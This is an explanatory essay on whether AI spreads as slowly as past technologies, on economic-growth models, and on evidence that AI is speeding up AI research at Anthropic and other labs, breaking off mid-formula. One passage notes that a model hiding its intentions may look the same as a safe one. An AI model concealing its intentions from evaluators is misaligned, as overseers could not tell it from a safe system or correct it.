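Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (new methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread that changes how organisations work). Narayanan traces one example through similar stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. Language models were the invention and an AI code editor was the product. Early adopters then made simple apps for themselves, and the last stage would be software tailored to each person.

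Electricity was slow to get through the later stages, and barely raised measured productivity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened. Factory owners gained little by simply switching to electric power. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, changed how they hired and trained people, and gave workers more autonomy.

Adoption is slowest where errors can cause serious harm. AlphaZero could learn chess within hours by playing against itself because losing a game harmed nobody. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But developers had to keep each round small enough to be safe, and the process took more than two decades. Many other fields have similar limits. Drugs and tax policies can't be tested on millions of people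 to give an AI more practice, and much of what organisations know is not written down.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that making a product available is different from getting people to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically, which shows how quickly some barriers can fall.

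AI may also spread faster than electricity did because it can help with its own adoption. An agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. This would help less with legal or political barriers. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology has long existed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for hospitals, courts and public agencies, but weaker for office work that one manager can reorganise.

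### AI companies can adopt AI first

An AI company can use better models in its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them. The loop in which better models find better algorithms runs inside the company, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it does not require economic output to rise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly the company's staff adopted AI for coding. Until 2023 they wrote their code themselves, then they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 agents were writing and editing whole files. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

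AI companies can move this fast because the people who build the tool also use it, and a mistake usually wastes some computing time without hurting anyone. They still face research bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, but those are separate from the barriers to adoption in the rest of the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a system's improvements to its own design cannot remove outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly separates faster progress in models from wider effects on society, and suggests that better capabilities will remove fewer barriers than people often assume.

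The reply is more convincing about deploying AI than about building it. A better algorithm would still need a medical licence and could not shorten a ten-year study of a drug's side effects. But a company could build an ASI and keep it in its own data centres, and the system would still meet the definition if no hospital used it. A shortage of chips, electricity or data could prevent the company from building it, but a slow-moving health service has little influence on any of those.

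The two researchers have since given self-improvement more weight. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026 Narayanan (2026) was telling machine-learning researchers, in the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, that people should take it seriously. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview that year, he still expected AI's integration into the economy to take decades.

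### A singularity in economic output

Economists' version of the singularity question is whether AI would make economic output grow ever faster. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, and in less than three years at 30%.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, considers both forms of runaway growth described earlier, one that keeps speeding up but stays finite and one that becomes infinite at a finite date. Either can happen in their models if machines take over all the necessary tasks, including finding new ideas. If some essential tasks are hard to automate, they can hold back total growth however good machines become at everything else.

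A simple economy with two sectors shows why. Suppose AI raises the output of software by 30% a year, while the output of personal care grows by 1% a year. People spend half their money on each at first and cannot easily replace one with the other. The elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so total output is:

Y = 2 / (1/S + 1/C)

S is the output of software and C the output of care, and both start at 1.

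| Year | Software | Care | Total output | Share of spending on software | Total growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 22% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 1.10 | 2.0 | 7% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.22 | 2.4 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Software output grows 190-fold in twenty years, but total output grows only 2.4-fold. Software becomes so cheap that further improvements add very little to total output, as in the earlier example of training costs. Nearly all spending goes to care, so the whole economy grows about as slowly as care does. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the same mechanism when they argue that whatever AI automates will lose value compared with human work.

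The result depends heavily on how well one product can replace the other. With an elasticity of 2 instead of 0.5, people would buy more and more software in place of care. Total output would then grow about 55-fold in twenty years, and its growth rate would approach 30%.

The example also assumes that care never improves any faster and that nobody changes jobs. Former programmers could become carers, which would raise total output, though only once. A larger objection is that removing bottlenecks is profitable. By year 10, 93% of spending goes on care, so anyone who automated part of it could earn a lot of money. Genewein and colleagues expect similar pressure to automate whichever cognitive tasks still need people.

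Aghion and his co-authors considered what happens if machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The economy can then grow at a constant rate for a long time, because new automation makes up for the falling value of the old. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since fitted a model of this kind to American data. Growth accelerates in their projection, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Those figures assume that machines improve roughly as they have in the past, which people who expect ASI dispute.

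### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to check whether an economic singularity is approaching. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper that a journal published in 2021, he reasoned that an approaching singularity should leave marks in ordinary economic statistics:

- Productivity growth should be speeding up.
- Capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, should be taking a growing share of income, because machines would be replacing workers.
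- The economy should be using more capital for each unit of output.
- Information technology should be a growing part of that capital.
- Consumers should be spending a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. A falling share would mean that other goods were becoming the bottleneck, as care does in the table.

Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth in particular was not speeding up. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that he thought they would take about a century to reach the levels a singularity requires.

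His data came from before the current AI boom. More recent figures allow only a rough update, but they show a similar pattern, with faster change in the measures that were already changing. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan relayed the journalist Derek Thompson's assessment that American economic growth was still average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of American business output at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947, so capital's share was unusually high. The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

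Neither of the positive signs is strong evidence. Labour's share of income began falling long before language models could do office work. Companies buy AI chips partly on expectations, so a fast-growing stock of chips reflects what investors believe, which may be wrong.

### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the opposing case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They asked whether AI that could replace people at most tasks might raise the world's economic growth rate about tenfold, to around 30% a year.

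They start from a feedback loop in economic history. For thousands of years, more people meant more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop broke when families in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra workers. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its profits directly on more AI workers.

Suppose an AI worker, with its share of chips, buildings and power supply, costs $100,000 to install and earns $60,000 a year after running costs. If its owner spends half of those earnings on installing more AI workers, the AI workforce grows by 30% a year. If better technology then halves the cost of installing a worker, the workforce grows by 60% a year. No human workforce can expand that fast, because raising and educating a person takes about twenty years.

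The weak point is the assumption that each extra worker will keep earning $60,000. If important tasks still need people, land or official permission, the millionth AI worker may have much less to do than the first. If its earnings fell to $10,000, the same policy would expand the workforce by only 5% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be very confident of it.

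Newer work connects this economic loop to AI development. GATE, a model that Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2025, simulates computing power, automation and investment together, and includes the cost of expanding quickly. The 2026 theory by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also links the economic loop to AI development.

Both sides could use nearly the same equations, because they disagree mainly about which tasks will remain beyond machines. An ASI would by definition beat large groups of experts at virtually every cognitive task, so few purely intellectual bottlenecks would be left. The remaining bottlenecks would be physical work, scarce materials and energy, legal requirements, and jobs in which customers insist on a person. These could still hold growth well below 30%, but cheap robots, which an ASI could presumably help design, would remove many of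 them. The argument for gradual change is therefore much stronger for the years before ASI than for the years after.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could speed up dramatically while the economy carries on much as before. Cunningham and colleagues explain how by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration described earlier does not include the broad ones.

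For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the gains from better algorithms have to keep reaching them. Cunningham and colleagues add a term for this, which measures how the response of broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve:

direct effect + strength of the narrow loop + change in the broad response > 1

In the invented example that was above the threshold, the first two terms came to 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Suppose the last term is −0.3, so that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency weakens the response of broad capabilities by about 19%. The total is then 0.9. With each doubling, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by about 15%, while the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 7%. The company's customers would therefore see progress slow down even during a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency.

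AI could accelerate progress in only a narrow area, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, whereas practical work may need data that nobody has collected. The acceleration would probably spread to other work that is easy to check, and so affect the economy, but very unevenly.

A narrow acceleration might also turn into a broad one. An AI working only to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while they work. Either discovery would help in law, management and medicine too. The economy might therefore look normal for years and then change quickly, with no sign in the output figures beforehand.

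### What productivity figures can show

Businesses report very small effects so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, a productivity gain of less than half a per cent a year. Since output would rise by less than productivity, these forecasts also imply slightly less human work.

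These answers are good evidence that AI had not yet replaced workers on a large scale, but weaker evidence about how useful AI is. Executives may not know how much their staff use it, and a firm may gain little until it reorganises, as factories did with electricity. Measures of economic output also leave out benefits that people get free or cheaply. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that the value to users is substantially larger than the companies' revenue.

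Growth figures are close to useless as a warning of ASI, because AI research is such a small part of the economy. Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on research, and AI doubles what it gets for the money. The extra research is worth about 0.04% of world output, which is far too little to notice in the statistics, even if it brings ASI years closer. One would therefore expect average growth whether ASI was two years away or fifty.

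Faster growth would be ambiguous too, because building data centres immediately adds to output whether or not the AI they run proves useful. A better sign of broad capability would be rising output per worker in industries that use AI but do not build it, especially those where mistakes are expensive.

### Harm can spread faster than benefits

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without the long process of changing an organisation. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks the risks justify extraordinary measures, such as government limits on which models companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to strengthen defences across society, because they expect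 rivals to match any restricted model within months.

If technology spreads as slowly as they argue, that plan will be harder to carry out, because defenders are often the slowest organisations to adopt it. A criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a year to approve the software that would protect it. Faster AI progress would mean more new models during that year.

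## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI now helps to build AI at every leading company, so recursive self-improvement in the weak sense has begun. People disagree about how much this speeds up progress and whether the speed-up could continue by itself. Economic statistics can't show either, so the best evidence comes from inside a few AI companies. Most of that evidence depends on a measure of each model's capability.

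### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A test that was too hard for every model in 2023 may be too easy for every model in 2026, so no single test covers the whole period. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI dealt with this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by putting models and tests on one scale. Their approach resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers:

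expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and k describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Suppose that k is 1 for two tests, and that three models get these scores:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 50% | did not take it |
| 2024 model | 88% | 27% |
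| 2026 model | did not take it | 73% |

By the formula, a score of 88% puts the 2024 model 2 units above the 2023 model. On the hard test, the 2024 model's score of 27% puts it 1 unit below the test's difficulty, while the 2026 model is 1 unit above. The 2026 model is therefore 2 units above the 2024 model and 4 units above the 2023 model, although the 2023 and 2026 models never took the same test. Because real scores are noisy and k varies between tests, a program estimates the values that best fit all the results at once.

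The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to tests of coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. The method uses no information about dates or compute, yet Ho and colleagues found that capability rose linearly over time, so an acceleration should appear as a steeper line.

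The index becomes less reliable when models get nearly everything right. A rise from 98% to 99% on a test counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so one lucky answer can make a strong model look much stronger.

A steeper trend line also doesn't show what caused the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Human researchers developed the first reasoning models, so the acceleration is weak evidence on whether AI was speeding up its own development.

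### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about causes comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people would, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

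METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

The estimated speedup depends on where the analyst places the turning point. In April 2026 Anthropic tried two in its own data. With the turning point at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9 times as fast. With it one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.3 times as fast. Few models came after either turning point, so each one had a large effect on the later growth rate.

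METR had more models to work with, but its estimate still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the analysis. The confidence interval leaves out this uncertainty because it is calculated using a single method. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. This judgement applies only to well-specified tasks.

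Unreleased models affected the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 that excluded the newest models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that an outsider who looked only at released models could have argued that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in the rate.

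Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The worry about speeding up other companies is a reasonable safety concern, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's word.

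There are reasons to give METR's account some weight. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's dependence on companies for access is harder to fix, and it acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises their redactions.

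Anthropic had been more cautious in a public document in August, saying that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

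The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The uncertainty, from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so a company that waits for proof that it has passed 2 will probably act late.

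### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and calls this judgement very uncertain. A pace of 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is an important part of its public reasoning. Before the assessment, METR would have found a marked acceleration surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on more compute. Without faster growth in compute, some other input would have had to grow a great deal. Anthropic's use of AI did, and METR found that interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR did not rule out other causes, and it thinks they played a large part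 in late 2025, before AI's contribution grew. But evidence can be consistent with a doubling without showing that AI caused it, and METR could not publish much of what shaped its judgement.

Some of the other explanations have become weaker. When Mythos Preview came out in April, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its high score might be a fluke, that Anthropic might be catching up after lagging on the index, or that the company might have made one unusually large increase in training compute. Several more strong models have made a fluke less likely, and METR's finding on training compute counts against the last suggestion. Anthropic may still have been catching up, which would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers.

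Anthropic may also have given its researchers many more chips for experiments, an explanation that METR's finding on training compute does not rule out. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace through labour alone. If research compute also doubled, researchers would need to be only twice as productive, and the extra chips would account for 45% of the speedup. If METR's 80% covers both AI and the chips that went with it, AI's share would be 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share was below half.

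AI arguably deserves credit for the chips too, because a company has a stronger reason to buy its researchers more computing power if AI lets them test twice as many ideas. Both ways of assigning credit make sense, but Tadepalli's is more useful to a government that wants to slow the process, because it implies that limiting research compute would work even if researchers kept their AI assistants.

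AI had sped up Anthropic's research mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The size of the speed-up is more striking because people still chose the research and directed most of it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

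A simple example shows why that change could matter more than it seems to. A researcher has ten tasks of three hours each and gives them all to agents, then spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures by hand:

| Agents' success rate | Checking | Redoing failures | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | | | 30 hours | |
| 23% | 5 hours | 23.1 hours | 28.1 hours | 7% |
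| 46% | 5 hours | 16.2 hours | 21.2 hours | 42% |

The success rate only doubles, but the gain is six times as large, because at a 23% success rate, checking the agents' work takes up most of the time they save. A company can therefore use agents heavily for a long time with little gain and then speed up quite suddenly.

OpenAI's percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers probably choose tasks they expect an agent to complete, which makes the agents look better than they would on all research. But as agents improve, people give them harder work, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement.

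The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A company would be unlikely to use that much if it thought it gained nothing, although running its own models costs OpenAI less than the list price. But spending is a poor guide to output, because OpenAI's token use has grown far more than its number of experiments.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November,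 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both accounts may be right. If new ideas became 30% harder to find while AI made researchers 30% more productive, the index would rise as steadily as before, but it would have slowed without AI. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is the better evidence about pace because it is based on measurements, but a steady rise in the index does not rule out a contribution from AI.

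It is harder to explain why Anthropic would have doubled its pace when Google DeepMind did not. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or the two indexes may measure different things. Part of Anthropic's rise may also come from catching up. Outsiders can't yet tell which explanations are right, because neither company publishes all the data behind its index.

### What lines of code can show

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the line count ignores the quality of the code.

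Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that the increase in code implies researchers had become more than twice as productive. In one simple case, coding makes up a third of a researcher's work and the rest goes no faster. If output depends on code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3), eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If coding made up a larger share of the work, the gain would be larger.

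The argument depends on each new line of code being worth as much as an old one. If half the new code were padding, the useful amount would rise only fourfold and the gain in this example would drop from 100% to 59%. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, states this assumption and notes that colleagues disagree with the conclusion. METR also found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automated tests in a well-known benchmark.

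Tom's Hardware also reports Anthropic figures that measure ability more directly. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another internal test measures how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

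A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code was very inefficient. Specialists have already worked for years on the code that companies use for their largest training runs, and AlphaEvolve saved 1% on that kind of code. The test is good evidence that models are getting better at optimisation, but the 52-fold figure does not measure how much faster anyone's research has become.

### Trials and self-reports

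In 2025, METR tested whether AI speeds up programming with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. Each programmer supplied a list of real tasks, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed that it had made them 20% faster.

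The trial is old evidence about AI, since most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. But it still shows that skilled workers can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and found that it no longer worked well. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. If AI made half of all programmers three times as fast and the other half 10% faster, and everyone in the first group refused, the trial would measure a gain of only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who joined, and it could not reliably measure time for people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks that AI probably helped more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its new estimate is too low and too unreliable to show how much more.

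Surveys avoid the problem of refusal, but people may again deceive themselves about how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically said that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap makes sense because people use AI for many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but nine of them may add little value.

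The largest figures come from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because a faster individual does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An earlier METR review (2026) criticized another Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

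Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a test for the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported in the spring. In this thought experiment, Anthropic could give up AI and in exchange have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. If AI made employees four times as productive, the company would have no preference between the two. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

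Even so, the self-reports and the benchmark figures are closer than they look. Under Tadepalli's formula, a fourfold rise in labour with no extra research compute would make progress 2.1 times as fast, and a twelvefold rise would make it 3.9 times as fast. The spring figure would therefore fit METR's estimate almost exactly, while the October figure would be too high. The match may be a coincidence, because research compute also grew and nobody has checked the fourfold figure.

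### Public records of progress

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, so each new record comes from better methods rather than more chips. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, published by METR in April 2026, separates the contributions made by people from those made by AI agents. Anyone can check the records, so they are much harder to exaggerate than answers to a poll. They can still mislead, because a method that helps a tiny model may do nothing for a large one.

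In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked at the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. The number of discoveries depends on how much effort goes into searching as well as on how productive each researcher is. If ten times as many people search for software flaws, they will find more of them even if AI makes none of those people faster. The best ideas for training AI are also missing from public records, because companies keep them secret.

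Results from the last few months clearly show that AI is speeding up discovery in mathematics. This is weaker evidence about AI development than it seems, because checking a proof takes far less computation than testing a new training method.

### Judging research ideas

When experiments are expensive, a good researcher saves time by choosing the right ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can do this by having them choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

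If a laboratory had 1,000 pairs of proposals and enough chips to test one from each, it would pick the better proposal 500 times by guessing, 600 times with the best model and 770 times with human judgement. The model's improvement over guessing would be a little over a third of a person's. But the model's rate was estimated from only 92 pairs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and it might be no better than guessing.

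More capable models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These models had become much better at mathematics and programming over the same period, which suggests that research judgement does not automatically improve with those skills. But the test's labels are opinions, and experts on safety research often disagree.

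If AI speeds up research on making models more capable more than it speeds up safety research, the methods for controlling AI will fall further behind the systems they have to control. This could happen because capability research often has a score that shows whether an idea worked, so an automated laboratory can try many ideas and keep the best. Safety research has fewer trusted scores, because a model that hides its intentions well may look the same as a safe one.

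### How the pace can double without running away

A doubled pace does not necessarily mean that acceleration has become self-sustaining. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each ECI point raised research productivity by about 9%, below the 15% needed, so the feedback loop had a strength of only 0.56.

Both can be true because Anthropic keeps adding people and chips. In the calibration, these growing inputs only just made up for the growing difficulty of research before AI helped, so the pace stayed the same. Now suppose AI adds a loop with a strength of 0.56. The outside inputs still produce one unit of progress, better AI turns that into a further 0.56, and that produces another 0.31, and so on:

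1 + 0.56 + 0.31 + 0.18 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.56) = about 2.3

The pace would rise to about 2.3 times its old level and stay there. For a loop with a strength of 1 or more, the sum has no finite value. A simple model that starts the loop at full strength in year 0 gives the following paces, compared with the old one:

| Years since AI began to help | Loop strength 0 | Loop strength 0.56 | Loop strength 1.2 |
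|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | no finite value |
| 3 | 1 | 2.2 | |

Progress reaches twice its old pace in both of the last two columns. In one, that is close to the fastest pace the loop ever produces, and in the other it happens about a year before the model breaks down. An observer can't determine from METR's figure of 1.9 which column describes the real world.

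The columns also differ in what happens if the outside inputs stop growing. With a strength of 0.56, a company that had doubled its pace and then froze its staff and chips would return to its old pace after about a year. With a strength of 1.2, it would keep speeding up. A government trying to stop the process by limiting chips would therefore have a much better chance if the strength were 0.56.

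The model is simplified. AI's help grew gradually, larger training runs also raise capability, and AI cannot replace chips as easily as the calculation assumes. The strength of 0.56 also depends on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If the true gain was only twofold, each ECI point was worth about 4.4%, the loop's strength was 0.28, and the pace would settle at about 1.4 times the old one. The range of 1.4 to 2.3 covers most of METR's estimates, so the evidence fits a loop that is useful but too weak to sustain itself.

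The feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development may be getting stronger as agents begin to finish whole tasks. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress in algorithms, compute or data over the following twelve months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### What data would decide the matter

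The most useful thing to measure would be how much more productive a better model makes researchers. If each ECI point raised productivity by 9%, the 16 points between Anthropic's early 2025 model and Opus 4.8 would make researchers about four times as productive. At 15% a point, they would be more than nine times as productive. A company could test these predictions by randomly assigning research teams the older or newer model and counting how many of their improvements survive in the next large training run. The teams would dislike working with the older model, as METR's programmers did, but a company can require it for a few weeks.

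The Slack polls can't replace such an experiment. Taken at face value, a twelvefold gain would put the loop above the threshold only if the newest internal model were less than about 18 points ahead of the early 2025 one. Anthropic's models have been gaining well over 20 points a year, so the newest model's lead is probably larger than that, which would mean the loop is not above the threshold.

Companies could also publish their research compute separately from training compute. If the number of chips Anthropic uses for research had grown no faster than before, Tadepalli's explanation would fail, and most of the acceleration would be due to AI. Much faster growth would mean that more of the acceleration depended on buying chips. Anthropic already shares figures like these with METR, and competitors would learn little about its methods from a quarterly total.

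The next year of scores will also help distinguish a loop like the one in the middle column, which should bring the pace close to its limit, from a loop above the threshold, which should keep steepening the line. The index needs harder tests for this, because METR found that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. It also needs scores for unreleased models, because if a company publishes results only when it releases a model, the public could learn of a second doubling several months after it began.

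## When it might happen and what would change the forecasts

Many forecasts of when AI will take over AI research start from a METR chart of leading models' *time horizons*, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a two-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do rather than how long the model runs, since an agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

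### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write this curve is:

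chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

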